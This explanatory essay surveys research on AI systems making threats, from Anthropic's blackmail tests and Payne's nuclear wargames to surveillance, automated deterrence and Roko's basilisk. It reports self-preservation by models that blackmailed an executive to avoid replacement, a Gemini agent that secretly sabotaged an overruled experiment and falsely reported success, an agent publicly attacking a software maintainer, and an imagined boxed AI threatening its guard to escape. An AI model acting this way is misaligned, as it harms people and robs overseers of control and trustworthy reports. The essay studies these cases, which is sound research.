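In tests, AI systems have threatened to expose an affair, to file a damaging report on a colleague and to launch nuclear weapons. Researchers know more about when AI systems make such threats than about whether the threats work. In the experiments that measured how targets responded, the targets were other AI systems, not people.

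### Blackmail in a fictional company

In June 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published tests of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves with tools such as an email account. In the best-known test, an agent named Alex handled all of a fictional company's email and had instructions to serve American interests. The emails showed that the company was adopting a more global outlook and that Kyle Johnson, a new executive, would replace Alex that afternoon with a model that shared this outlook. They also showed that Johnson was having an affair.

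Anthropic tried the scenario on 16 models from several developers. Nobody told the models to use blackmail, but 12 of the 16 did in more than half of the runs. The table shows the results for eight of the models.

| Model | Developer | Runs with blackmail |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | xAI | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 79% |
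| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 15% |
| Qwen3-235B | Alibaba | 9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 0% |

In an earlier version of the test, Claude Opus 4 threatened to tell the executive's wife and superiors about the affair. This was a compellent threat, and it came with an explicit assurance: "Cancel the 5pm wipe, and this information remains confidential."

The high rates depend on how Anthropic wrote the emails, which made blackmail look like the only option. Johnson's colleagues had already tried and failed to change his mind, nobody could reach the chief executive or the board in time, and his likely successors agreed with him. An agent in a real office would usually have other options, and Anthropic found that the models preferred ethical ones when available. The 96 per cent rate therefore does not estimate how often Claude Opus 4 would blackmail someone at work.

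Anthropic also varied the models' reasons for blackmail. When the emails made clear that Alex would not be replaced and its instructions didn't conflict with the company's plans, no model misbehaved. Either a planned replacement or a conflict of goals was enough to make some models behave harmfully. The company was going to wipe Alex however it behaved, so the plan gave Alex no reason to behave well, and the blackmail was not a response to a threat of punishment.

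The models may have recognised a contrived test and played along. To check this, Anthropic told Claude to decide whether it was in a test before acting. Claude misbehaved more often when it stated that the situation was real than when it stated that the situation was a test. This is some evidence against that explanation, although a model's statement may not reflect what drove its behaviour.

The test can't show whether the blackmail would have worked, because Johnson was fictional. A real executive would have good reasons to refuse. He could cut off the agent's access to email, or wipe it early. Cancelling the wipe would give him little assurance, because the agent would still know about the affair and could make another demand the next day. But in one demonstration the message arrived seven minutes before the deadline, and an executive with his marriage and job at stake might not think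 this through.

### Training the behaviour away

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, traced the blackmail mainly to a gap in the safety training of the Claude 4 models. Almost all of that training consisted of conversations without tool use, so the model had little guidance for a situation where it could send emails by itself. They think the model treated the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and behaved like an AI character in the text it had learned from, which included a lot of science fiction.

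Researchers tested this explanation by training a model on new stories about AI systems that behave well and on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent, even though the stories were not specifically about blackmail.

They also trained Claude Sonnet 4 on examples of an AI facing dilemmas like those in the tests. The table shows how often the model misbehaved after this training, averaged over the blackmail test and two others, in which it could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

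| Additional training | Average rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples in which the AI behaves well | 15% |
| Examples in which it also explains its ethical reasons | About 3% |
| A larger set of examples with reasons | About 1% |

Examples of good behaviour helped much more when they included the reasons for it. Kutasov and colleagues then got a similar improvement with about one twenty-eighth as much text, using examples in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI only gave advice. These examples looked very different from the tests, so the improvement is more likely to carry over to other situations.

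A low blackmail rate in tests can be misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on dilemmas like those in the tests, had a blackmail rate near zero. But in situations unlike those dilemmas, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not had that training. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training can stop the tested behavior without fixing the underlying problem, which then becomes harder to detect. Their results also cover only Anthropic's models, so they show that training can change a model's tendency to make threats, but not that other developers have changed it in theirs.

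### Agents that don't need a threat

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for new problems in models from six developers. In their simulations, agents secretly changed code, helped a user commit fraud, mislabelled transcripts and coached people to disclose confidential information. None of these is a threat, but the secret code changes help to explain when an agent would need to make one.

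In that simulation, an agent running on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on a fictional research project and objected to a planned experiment. The project leader overruled it and restricted where it could post messages. The agent wrote in its reasoning that if it cancelled the experiment, the team would notice and probably start it again. Instead, it replaced a file so that the experiment would run normally but have no effect, and then reported success. It admitted what it had done only when the project leader asked detailed questions.

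Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs, and did so secretly in 11 of them. Ten of the other 11 models never interfered secretly, although most of them sometimes blocked or changed the experiment and told the team.

A threat works only if it changes someone else's decision. Alex could send emails, but it had no obvious way in the scenario to stop the wipe without Johnson. An agent that can alter the files itself doesn't need anyone to give in, and making a threat would only lead people to watch it more closely. As companies give agents more access to their systems, agents may make fewer threats without becoming any more obedient.

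These simulations don't show that such a shift has happened. Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that produced failures, refined some of those scenarios against particular models, and ran each model only 20 times. They caution against using the results to rank models.

### An attack on a software maintainer

Lynch and colleagues also mention a real case, the MJ Rathbun incident. An autonomous agent running on OpenClaw, software that gives AI models broad permissions and tools, proposed a change to matplotlib, which programmers use to draw charts. After one of matplotlib's volunteer maintainers rejected the change, the agent published an article attacking him personally. Lynch and colleagues describe this as an attempt to coerce him into reversing his decision.

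Unlike in the blackmail test, the agent did the harm before the maintainer had a chance to avoid it. That left him little reason to give in. Even if the agent had taken the article down, other people could have kept copies. An attack like this might work better on other maintainers, who could become more reluctant to reject an agent's work after hearing about it. It would then be closer to general deterrence than to blackmail.

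An agent may also carry out a threat more readily than a person would. It can write and publish an article very quickly, and it can't go to prison for blackmail or lose friends over it. A person who runs the agent could face those consequences, but only if someone can identify that person.

Lynch and colleagues mention the incident only briefly, as a warning sign. It shows that an agent can put pressure on a real person outside a test, even over something as small as a rejected piece of code. One case isn't enough to tell how often agents do this or how people usually respond.

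### Threats in simulated nuclear crises

Experiments with AI systems on both sides can at least record what the target did after a threat. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in total.

On each turn, both leaders chose at the same time from 30 actions, which ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Before acting, each announced, truthfully or not, what it intended to do, and could say how it would respond to the other side's behaviour. Each could also see how well the other's recent announcements had matched its actions.

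Payne counted 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that". The opponent chose a less aggressive action on the next turn after 77 of them (27 per cent), and stayed at the same level or escalated after the other 208. Payne concluded that threats failed more often than they succeeded.

The figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often opponents de-escalated on turns when nobody had threatened them. Threats may have helped if that rate was 15 per cent, but may have made things worse if it was 40 per cent. Even that comparison would be imperfect, because a leader probably makes more threats when a crisis is already getting worse.

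The count also treats threats meant to deter an opponent as if they were meant to make it back down. In one game, GPT-5.2 warned that it would respond if its opponent advanced further or used nuclear weapons. An opponent that stayed where it was would have done what the threat demanded, but Payne counts a threat as successful only if the opponent de-escalated. Some of the 208 apparent failures may therefore have been successful deterrence.

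In other ways, the count makes threats look more effective than they were. "De-escalation" meant only a less aggressive action, so an opponent could de-escalate without meeting the threatener's demand. In all 21 games, no model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession, even a symbolic one. The 27 per cent figure therefore cannot be compared with the 41 per cent of threats between real states that ended in full compliance.

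The rules gave the models good reason not to back down. The side that chose the more aggressive action generally gained territory from the other, in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. Some scenarios also included warnings that backing down would drive away allies or invite new challenges. A real government has similar worries, but its decisions also put actual cities and lives at risk.

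GPT-5.2 made 241 of the 285 threats, Claude 34 and Gemini 10, so the overall rate mainly describes how opponents responded to GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 often threatened and then did little, and its opponents learned to discount what it said. Claude followed up its threats more consistently, but opponents de-escalated after only 29 per cent of them, compared with 27 per cent of GPT-5.2's. Credibility seems to have made little difference, although Claude's 34 threats are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

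An opponent's record could also mislead. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models when there was no deadline, but won six of eight when the game ended on a fixed turn and territory would decide the winner. In one of those eight games, Gemini dismissed GPT-5.2's nuclear warnings as a bluff, and GPT-5.2 then ordered several nuclear strikes. Gemini had judged the threat by earlier turns, when GPT-5.2 might still have recovered without carrying it out, but with the deadline close, GPT-5.2 was almost certain to lose if it held back.

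Believing the other side's threats didn't reliably make the models cautious either. When Claude played against itself, both sides found each other highly credible, yet the game escalated to nuclear use by the fourth turn and ended by the seventh. Two copies of GPT-5.2 also found each other credible, but they played all 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. Each result comes from a single game, and Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistical conclusions.

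### Coercion over a meeting

*Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studied a much smaller conflict, but with a comparison group. Two AI assistants had to agree on a time for a meeting between the people they worked for. Each person's preferred hour clashed with something important in the other's calendar. In every case, exactly one hour was acceptable to both people.

In some runs, the researchers told one assistant to use coercion to get the hour it preferred. It could file a critical review of the other assistant's user, which the user's managers would see, or report the other assistant for misconduct, which might get it suspended. AI systems may not experience harm as people do, but Smith and colleagues point out that these systems depend on things such as access to tools, which a threat can target.

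The table compares these runs with others in which the assistant had instructions to negotiate fairly or to use persuasion.

| Instruction | Got its preferred hour | Got another acceptable hour | No meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiate fairly | 2.7% | 96.8% | 0% |
| Persuade | 36.3% | 28.7% | 34.9% |
| Coerce | 53.5% | 1.8% | 44.7% |

The assistants told to coerce got their preferred meeting hour about 20 times as often as those that negotiated fairly, but they gave up an almost certain compromise. Smith and colleagues scored the preferred hour as 1, an acceptable hour as 0.5, and no meeting as 0. An assistant that refuses to compromise therefore averages more than the 0.5 for a compromise only if it gets its preferred hour more than half the time. The average score was 0.54 with coercion and 0.51 with fair negotiation, so coercion gained very little overall.

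The average combines very different results for the three targets. Google's Gemma 4 gave up the hour in 79 per cent of coercion runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini in 73 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in only 13 per cent, and 83 per cent of its runs ended without a meeting. An assistant that used coercion without knowing which target it faced would therefore risk getting no meeting.

The 44.7 per cent failure rate is an upper bound, because the researchers mistakenly stopped the coercion runs after eight messages instead of 12. Every run without a meeting had reached that limit, and some targets might have given in with four more messages.

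Threats also don't account for all of the 53.5 per cent success rate. The researchers had forbidden the coercing assistant to concede its preferred hour or propose another, and a target may give in to an assistant that won't compromise. The assistants told to persuade had instructions to hold out unless something important changed, and they got their preferred hour in 36 per cent of runs without any way to punish the target. The difference between the two rates doesn't isolate the effect of threats, because the persuading assistants could compromise and had more time. Some of the assistants told to coerce also made no threat. Two Claude models made one in only 21 of about 4,460 coercion runs across the scheduling task and other tasks in the study.

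Assistants scored lower on average when they used coercive techniques than when they negotiated fairly, and lowest when they escalated. Escalation may not have caused the talks to fail, since an assistant has no reason to escalate against a target that has already agreed. But the critical review gave a target little reason to agree once the assistant had filed it, because nobody could withdraw it.

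Smith and colleagues also tested AI systems that oversee other agents' work and found that coercion influenced the overseers less, and less consistently, than persuasion or deception did.

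## What changes when machines detect and punish

Police officers can't watch every street, soldiers sometimes refuse to shoot, and governments often decide that carrying out a threat would do them more harm than good. An AI system that threatened people, or a ruler who used one, might escape some of these limits. Researchers have measured how automated surveillance affects protest and used surveys to test reactions to automated threats. There are arguments but little data for the claims that machines would make a ruler's forces more obedient or a powerful party's promises harder to believe.

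### Detection

A speed camera removes most of the usual steps between an offence and its punishment. It photographs the car and its number plate, and a fine follows without a victim having to report the offence or an officer having to make an arrest. Speed cameras generally reduce speeding and crashes nearby.

Automated enforcement could also change what offenders learn from experience. In the earlier example of Bayesian learning, one arrest in ten thefts lowered a beginner's estimate of the risk from 40 to 20 per cent. If a machine caught nine of the ten thefts, the estimate would rise to 73 per cent. This is only a calculation, and it applies best to offences people commit often, such as speeding.

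Better software helps less if the authorities have nothing to analyse. Even a very capable AI system couldn't help the Danish tax authority detect a plumber's undeclared cash payments unless the payments left a record somewhere.

The best early evidence on political surveillance comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) compared local unrest with police purchases of facial recognition software. According to MIT News, the study covered 9,267 incidents of unrest between 2014 and 2020 and almost 3 million government contracts.

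Police bought more facial recognition software after unrest, so Beraja and colleagues used the weather as a natural experiment. When people are protesting elsewhere in China, local weather such as thunder and rain helps predict whether an area will have unrest too. The researchers tested whether weather that favoured unrest had less effect where the police already had more facial recognition.

Weather favourable to unrest had a smaller effect in areas with more of the software. Weather one standard deviation more favourable to unrest raised unrest by 0.92 standard deviations in areas with an average amount of the software, but by only 0.69 in areas with one standard deviation more. A similar rise in the combined stock of software and high-resolution cameras cut the effect from 0.91 to 0.34. Cameras alone made no clear difference. Neither did AI bought by other government agencies, which makes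 it less likely that the result just reflects better-run local governments.

These figures show that the technology weakened one trigger for unrest, but not that it reduced unrest overall. In average weather, areas with more of the software had about as much unrest as others, and areas with more software and cameras combined had somewhat more unrest. Police may have kept buying equipment where unrest persisted. Beraja and colleagues don't claim that China's political stability depends mainly on AI.

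Facial recognition could prevent protests by frightening people or by helping the police find organisers in advance. *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a conference paper from August 2026, tried to separate these effects. It used 8.2 million street-view images to locate cameras in China and compared their positions with 136,330 protests. Cities with more facial recognition had fewer protests, especially where cameras were dense. Cameras alone suppressed protests only within about 200 metres, and may have pushed some protests 200 to 400 metres away.

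The local effect looks like deterrence, similar to the effect of the guards in Buenos Aires. The paper attributes the city-wide effect mainly to police stopping organisers before a crowd can form. That would make it closer to incapacitation than to deterrence, though the comparison between cities can't prove how the protests were prevented.

Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* that recorded dissent in China has kept rising despite the surveillance. In 2022, protests against COVID-19 lockdowns spread across the country and turned into open criticism of its leaders. Surveillance could still be reducing dissent even as the total rises. If protests would have grown from 100 to 200 a year without surveillance, and it prevented a quarter of those 200, observers would still see an increase from 100 to 150.

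Much less is known about self-censorship, since researchers can't easily count what people decide not to say. Tech Policy Press' *Surveillance Tech Heightens Chilling Effects for Disabled Protestors* notes that there may not be extensive evidence about how surveillance tools affect protesters, and that many people don't know how widely the authorities use them. Surveillance can't deter people who don't know about it. Police in India used a more visible method during mass youth protests over leaked exam papers, scanning crowds from vans with 360-degree cameras and facial recognition, according to the *AI for Individual Rights Newsletter* from HRF, a human rights campaign group. Activists are challenging this in court.

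### Machines that don't change sides

Some rulers have fallen because their soldiers refused to shoot, and machines might remove this check. A soldier may refuse because he has friends in the crowd or fears trial under a new government, but neither reason applies to a machine built to follow orders. In the earlier model of a soldier's choice, such a machine would shoot however likely the regime was to fall, so rumours that the ruler was about to flee wouldn't set off a wave of refusals among drones.

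No ruler is known to have defeated an uprising with machines that shoot by themselves, so this argument is untested. There is some evidence that surveillance technology reduces the need for police. Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese police departments hired fewer people a year after buying AI, and that a larger share of the new recruits had desk jobs. An MIT economist quoted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *How AI surveillance threatens democracy everywhere* (2024) suggests that autocracies with such technology may look less violent, because they can discourage unrest before it happens.

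But an automated force still depends on people to repair the machines, supply them with power and decide whom they should look for. Their cooperation remains a check on the ruler, though a smaller one. Suppose 500 technicians and operators replace 10,000 soldiers. The ruler has far fewer people to keep loyal and can afford to pay each of them more. However, each of the 500 replaces 20 soldiers on average, and a single saboteur might disable machines that do the work of a whole battalion.

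Machines that obey whoever controls them could also make coups easier. A general who wants to seize power normally has to persuade other officers to join him, and any of them might report him. With an automated force, he might need only the access codes and a few operators. Automation could therefore protect a ruler from popular uprisings but increase the risk that people close to him overthrow him.

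China's surveillance also relies on neighbourhood committees, local officials and community police stations, which existed long before the software. Carrozza and colleagues think the technology may matter most in countries without such a network, because their governments can now buy parts of a surveillance system that they could never have built. They would still need people to act on what the system detects.

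Developers could in principle build AI systems that refuse to attack peaceful crowds, but *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) describes reliable refusal as an unsolved technical problem. Someone with access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can also cheaply undo the usual safety training. A ruler can't count on perfect obedience either. In the tests described earlier, an agent secretly altered an experiment it had objected to.

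Errors are also a problem for the ruler. A machine could mistake a funeral procession for a protest where a soldier might notice the difference. If it then killed mourners, it could bring out many more people than a real protest would have.

### A threat that nobody can call off

Automation might also solve the commitment problem, in which a threatener would rather back down once the target has refused. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) tested this with nuclear threats. People in the United Kingdom were asked to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. In the scenario, Vladimir Putin first vaguely warned against using missiles or strike aircraft to defend Estonia. Respondents then read a version in which he explicitly threatened a nuclear strike if NATO did so.

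The first study split 800 members of the public into two halves. One half read that Putin would make the final decision to launch himself, and the other read that an AI system would launch automatically if it detected NATO missiles or aircraft. A later study used a similar scenario with 117 members of parliament (MPs), who saw both versions in random order. The table shows how their answers differed when the explicit threat was automated.

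| Question | Public, first study | MPs |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 12.3 points higher | 0.6 points higher |
| Chance of accidental nuclear use | Over 13 points higher | 1.6 points higher |
| Crossing the line | Strong opposition rose from 10.9% to 20% | Support fell by about 9 points |

The first two differences among MPs could easily be due to chance. Schwartz and Horowitz also ran a study with about 1,060 members of the public, removing the statement that a computer would make the final decision. Participants still found the automated threat more credible, but its effect on their willingness to cross the line was no longer clear.

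The MPs' answers are puzzling because automation made them more willing to back down without making the threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, or may have found backing down easier to justify to voters. Whether the threat was explicit also mattered. After the vague warning, 35 per cent of the public in the first study thought nuclear use was likely if NATO crossed the line, compared with 56 per cent after an explicit threat of either kind.

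The public's answers don't fit the earlier formula for when a target should comply. Automation raised people's estimates of the chance of a nuclear strike by about the same amount whether or not NATO crossed the line, so backing down should have looked no more worthwhile than before. People may have backed down because automation made the whole situation more frightening.

The survey also tested automation under favourable conditions, because respondents read that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was switched on. A real government would have to wonder whether the announcement was a bluff or whether someone could still turn the system off.

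Nobody can stop a truly automatic punishment when it is a mistake. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system wrongly reported an American nuclear attack. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm and didn't pass the warning on.

Suppose an automatic system has a 1 per cent chance each year of launching by mistake. Over 30 years, the chance of at least one mistaken launch is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26 per cent. If an officer reviews each launch and stops nine out of ten mistaken ones, the chance falls to about 3 per cent. But people often trust computers too much, which is called automation bias. If the officer stops only half, the chance is about 14 per cent.

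An officer who can stop a mistaken launch can also stop an intended one, so this safeguard weakens the commitment to launch. The Soviet Union accepted some of this loss by keeping a person in its "Dead Hand" system. If the system detected a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory and had no link to the leadership, it gave an official in a bunker the authority to decide whether to launch.

Mercy creates a similar difficulty with much smaller punishments. A police officer might let a speeding driver go because he is taking an injured child to hospital. A machine can make such exceptions only if someone has programmed them in or allowed an appeal, and other drivers can try to use every exception as an excuse.

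### Promises by a much stronger party

A promise to spare those who comply may be hardest to believe when the party making it is too strong to be punished for breaking it. In Cebul and colleagues' experiment, military superiority made a state's assurances slightly less believable, but no experiment has tested the effect of overwhelming superiority.

Patell and Guest consider a future in which the United States develops AI systems that would let it threaten other countries' survival without fear of retaliation. They are not sure such an advantage is possible. But a rival might attack first out of fear of it, so the United States would have reason to promise restraint.

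The rival would have reason to doubt the promise. Good behaviour today is weak evidence of how the United States would act once nobody could resist it, and a penalty that looks large today might be trivial to a country that AI had made far richer. The government's aims could also change if new people took office or if the same people wanted more once they had more power.

Spending money to show good intentions wouldn't solve this. Suppose an aggressive government would gain 1,000 by breaking the promise. If it spends 100 now to look peaceful, that money is gone whatever it does later, and it would still gain 1,000 by breaking the promise. It therefore has reason to spend the 100, avoid a war while it is vulnerable, and attack afterwards. A penalty of 1,200 that applies only if it breaks the promise would change its decision, because breaking it would then leave the government 200 worse off.

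Patell and Guest discuss several ways to create such a penalty or to make an attack harder.

| Method | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Public promise | Breaking it would damage the country's reputation | A dominant country may not care |
| Escrow | A third party would hold valuable assets, which the country would lose if it attacked | The country might take them back by force |
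| Active shields | Weapons would work only in response to an attack | Rivals would have to check for other weapons and guard against tricks |
| Automatic degradation | A detected first strike would disable the country's own key systems | A false alarm could disable them too |

One proposal for escrow is to keep AI chips in another country. The United States could use the chips remotely as long as it kept its promise, but the host country could seize or destroy them if it didn't. The chips would not have to be returned on a fixed date, after which nothing would back the promise.

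All these methods depend on a rival being able to check that the United States has no secret AI systems outside the arrangement, and that its current systems won't help build unrestricted successors. Patell and Guest consider the last three methods speculative and politically unlikely today.

But the promise may not need to be completely believable. Suppose a rival sees a 50 per cent chance that such an advantage is possible, a 60 per cent chance that the United States would get it first, and an 80 per cent chance that it would then abuse it. The total risk is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8, or 24 per cent. If the rival would go to war only over a risk above 20 per cent, lowering the last estimate to 65 per cent would be enough to prevent war. The promise may also need to last only until the rival catches up.

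The same reasoning applies to a ruler with automated forces, or to an AI system that had become much stronger than the people it threatened. A ruler who needs people to work, pay taxes and serve in the army has some reason to spare the obedient. The less he needs them, the more his promise to spare them depends on goodwill. The remedies would also be harder to apply, because citizens are much less able than a rival state to inspect weapons or hold assets.

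### What greater certainty leaves untouched

A system that catches nearly every offender can still accuse many innocent people. Suppose police scan a crowd of 50,000 that includes 50 people they want to find. If the software recognises 90 per cent of the wanted people and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others, it flags 45 wanted people and about 500 innocent ones. About one in twelve of the people flagged is wanted. If the police punish everyone the software flags, obeying the law gives people less protection from punishment.

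Some people would face more of these errors than others. Tech Policy Press warns that surveillance software could treat disability-related behaviour or an assistive device as suspicious. Simple automation can also repeat the same mistake across many cases. Australia's "Robodebt" scheme used averaged income figures from tax records to demand money from hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients, and the government later accepted that this was unlawful.

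Making punishment certain also does little to stop impulsive offences such as bar fights. A camera above the door makes an attacker easier to convict, but it can't step in to prevent the fight as an officer can.

Constant surveillance may also weaken people's other reasons to obey. Carrozza and colleagues argue that it can reduce trust in the institutions that carry it out, and they cite research linking lower trust to more protest. Censorship can draw attention to what it hides, since people who notice a post disappear may conclude that it mattered. If people obeyed mainly because they thought the authorities were legitimate, a government could end up needing machines to enforce rules that most people used to follow willingly.

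Surveillance doesn't remove the reasons for protest, such as unpaid wages, seized land or polluted water. Even if a system punished everyone who disobeyed and never harmed anyone who obeyed, people would have reason to comply only if the punishment were worse than the consequences of obeying. It may not be worse for a family about to lose its home and only income.

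## Threats attributed to a future AI, and policies of refusing to give in

The best-known threat attributed to an AI comes from a system that nobody has built. On 23 July 2010, according to the encyclopedia article *Roko's basilisk*, a user named Roko described it on LessWrong, an online forum about rational thinking. In legend a basilisk kills people with a glance, and if Roko was right, merely hearing his argument put people in danger. It has five steps:

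1. A powerful and benevolent AI could prevent a great deal of suffering, so it would want to have existed sooner.
2. People alive today can bring that date forward by giving money or work.
3. More of them would do so if they expected the AI to punish them for holding back.
4. The AI therefore has a reason to follow a policy of punishing people who held back.
5. The policy can influence only people who foresee it, so the AI would punish those who knew it might exist and spare those who had never heard of it.

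In Roko's version, the AI might punish even donors who gave less than all their disposable income. Roko meant this as an objection to building an AI that reasons this way, not as a call to help one.

### The AI in the box

Stuart Armstrong, who studies the risks of AI, proposed a related case. An AI runs on an isolated computer and can only exchange text with its guard. It threatens to create a million conscious copies of the guard and torture them unless he releases it. If he doesn't care about the copies, the AI adds that it has already created them, put them in exactly his situation, and will torture those who refuse. If this is true and he can't tell whether he is a copy, his chance of being the original is one in 1,000,001.

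This threat at least comes from a system that exists and has made a demand. But to copy the guard, the AI would need to know his brain in detail, and it could hardly learn that from typed conversation. Once he had refused, torturing the copies wouldn't get the AI released. And if he did release it, no one could make it keep its promises.

A policy of always switching the machine off when he hears such a threat is also a good defence for the guard. An AI that could copy his mind well enough to frighten him could also predict this response, so it would have good reason not to make the threat.

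### What the basilisk lacks

No AI has made the demand described in Roko's basilisk. A person guessed what a future AI might want, and anyone who decides to obey still has to guess how much help is enough to avoid punishment.

Once the AI exists, the threat has served its purpose. Punishing people for what they failed to do earlier would use resources without changing when the AI was built. This is the commitment problem again, but reputation, the usual remedy, isn't available. A new AI might want people to fear disobeying it, but punishing someone who had ignored an actual order would teach that lesson more clearly.

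The AI would therefore punish people only if something bound it to a policy of doing so, and nobody can inspect that policy now. Other imaginable AIs might instead punish people for building them recklessly or for helping a rival. If an AI that punishes people who help seems as likely as one that punishes people who refuse, helping is as likely to lead to harm as refusing, and no punishment, however severe, makes helping worthwhile.

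A defender can answer that the two chances are unlikely to be exactly equal. If the punishment is as bad as losing 10¹⁵ dollars, a difference of one in a trillion between them changes the expected loss by 1,000 dollars. Philosophers call this kind of threat Pascal's mugging. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) gives the example of an AI whose only goal is paperclips. Someone claims to control the universe and threatens to eradicate paperclips everywhere unless the AI hands over a small sum. The AI may pay even if it gives the claim only a one in a trillion chance of being true.

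Anyone can exploit a person who acts on such tiny differences in probability by inventing a bad enough punishment. Nobody can estimate these differences either. For example, a person who donates to an AI laboratory cannot tell whether the donation raises or lowers the risk of torture by one in a trillion.

### Choosing a policy instead of an act

Roko's argument relied on an unusual answer to the objection that punishment can't change the past. In causal decision theory, the standard account among philosophers, an act's value depends on what it causes, so a future AI gains nothing by punishing anyone for the past. In some newer theories, the value depends instead on the policy behind the act, including the effects of other people predicting that policy.

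The difference shows in a game called the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each get $10 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $15 and the other gets nothing. Causal decision theory recommends defecting, because that pays more whatever the other player does. But if you play against an exact copy of yourself, you will both make the same choice, so cooperating gets you $10 and defecting gets you $1. Timeless decision theory, proposed by LessWrong's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and updateless decision theory, developed by the cryptographer Wei Dai, both recommend cooperating in this case.

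An AI that followed such a theory might punish people for their past conduct if they had been able to predict that it would. Suppose the AI values existing sooner at 1,000 and carrying out the punishments at −10, and fear of punishment raises the chance that it exists sooner by 3 percentage points. The table shows each policy's value to the AI.

| Policy | People can tell which policy the AI will follow | People are equally afraid either way |
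|---|---|---|
| Punish | 30 − 10 = 20 | 30 − 10 = 20 |
| Don't punish | 0 | 30 |

Punishing is the better policy for the AI only if people can tell whether it would punish. People today can't read the code of a machine that doesn't exist, so the second column describes their position better. Yudkowsky similarly wrote in 2014 that a blackmailing AI would much prefer to have people believe the threat without having to use any resources to carry it out.

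One defender of the basilisk has replied that a person who follows the same simple line of reasoning as the AI will reach the same conclusion, and so can predict what it will do without knowing its whole code. The defender also suggests that rival AIs might cooperate instead of making threats that cancel out.

This reply assumes that a person can guess what will settle the question for a mind far more capable than their own. The same reasoning also supports the opposite conclusion. If people who think it through refuse to help, punishing them gains nothing, and an AI that thinks it through will leave them alone. The defender accepts that either answer might be self-fulfilling, and in the end argues that the torture is so severe that it outweighs its low probability, which is very close to Pascal's mugging.

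I think the basilisk fails as a threat, mainly because nobody can observe the policy it depends on. But its critics haven't proved that agents using these decision theories would always resist blackmail. Nobody has fully formalised the theories, let alone worked out which threats such agents would make to one another.

### Fear without a threatener

An unsound argument can still frighten people. *Roko’s Basilisk or Pascal’s?*, a scholarly article on how the thought experiment draws on older religious arguments, reports that the thought experiment caused "uproar and anxiety" on the forum.

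A stronger claim, which is harder to confirm, appears in a Slate article quoted in the blog post *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference*. The article attributed to Yudkowsky the claim that Roko had given several LessWrong users nightmares and brought them to the point of breakdown. Roko had mentioned only one person with nightmares. Neither account mentions anyone who gave money or went to work on AI because of the threat, so they are evidence that the threat distressed people, but not that anyone complied with it.

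Yudkowsky deleted Roko's post and banned the topic for several years, but the ban drew far more attention to the post. Many outsiders took his reaction as a sign that he believed the argument. He later said he had thought the argument was wrong, but worried that some variant might work and saw no benefit in spreading the idea.

### Refusing every threat

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) describes a threat that depends on predicting how the target will respond, rather than on a future AI punishing past behavior. A researcher who can read an AI system's original code considers releasing a virus. The virus will cost the researcher and the system $150 million each unless the system pays the researcher $100 million to deactivate it. The researcher releases it only when confident that the system will pay.

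Once the virus is out, paying $100 million is better than losing $150 million. But the researcher releases the virus only if the code shows that the system will reason this way and pay, so a system whose code shows that it will refuse loses nothing.

A system that follows causal decision theory could rewrite itself to refuse future blackmail. But the theory gives it no reason to do this against a researcher who already has its original code, because rewriting itself now can't change the researcher's copy. A system that chooses policies would reason that its original code leads to the same decision it is making now. If it refuses, a researcher who predicted its behaviour correctly will have expected the refusal.

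The policy doesn't have to be perfectly reliable to work. If c is the chance that the system pays, a researcher who cares only about the average result gains by releasing the virus if

100c > 150(1 − c)

which is true when c is above 60 per cent. A system that paid half the time would already be a bad target. This calculation assumes that the researcher can't call off the virus after a refusal. Someone who can bluff for nothing may try a threat even when the target is unlikely to pay.

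A system that refuses to pay loses $150 million instead of $100 million if the researcher carries out the threat anyway. The researcher might misread the code, or want to frighten other targets. The refusing system still loses less on average than one that is always blackmailed and always pays, provided the chance of such an attack is below two in three. If the threatened harm were $10 billion, the chance would have to be below 1 per cent.

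A threatener can also commit to ignoring any policy of refusal. Both sides then have a reason to commit first, and if both do, the threatener carries out the threat, as in the game of chicken. Yudkowsky proposes refusing just often enough to make the demand unprofitable. Suppose two people can share $10 only if they agree on a split. $5 each would be fair, but one demands $6. If the other accepts slightly less than five times in six, the demand earns slightly less than $5 on average. This removes the reason to demand more than $5, but both get nothing about one time in six.

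A threat can also be hard to tell from an offer. A rival who attacks a business only to extract a payment is making a threat, but one who would attack anyway to win customers, and asks for money to stop, is offering something the business might reasonably buy. A policy of refusing threats but accepting trades therefore depends on judging the other side's motives, and mistakes in either direction are harmful.

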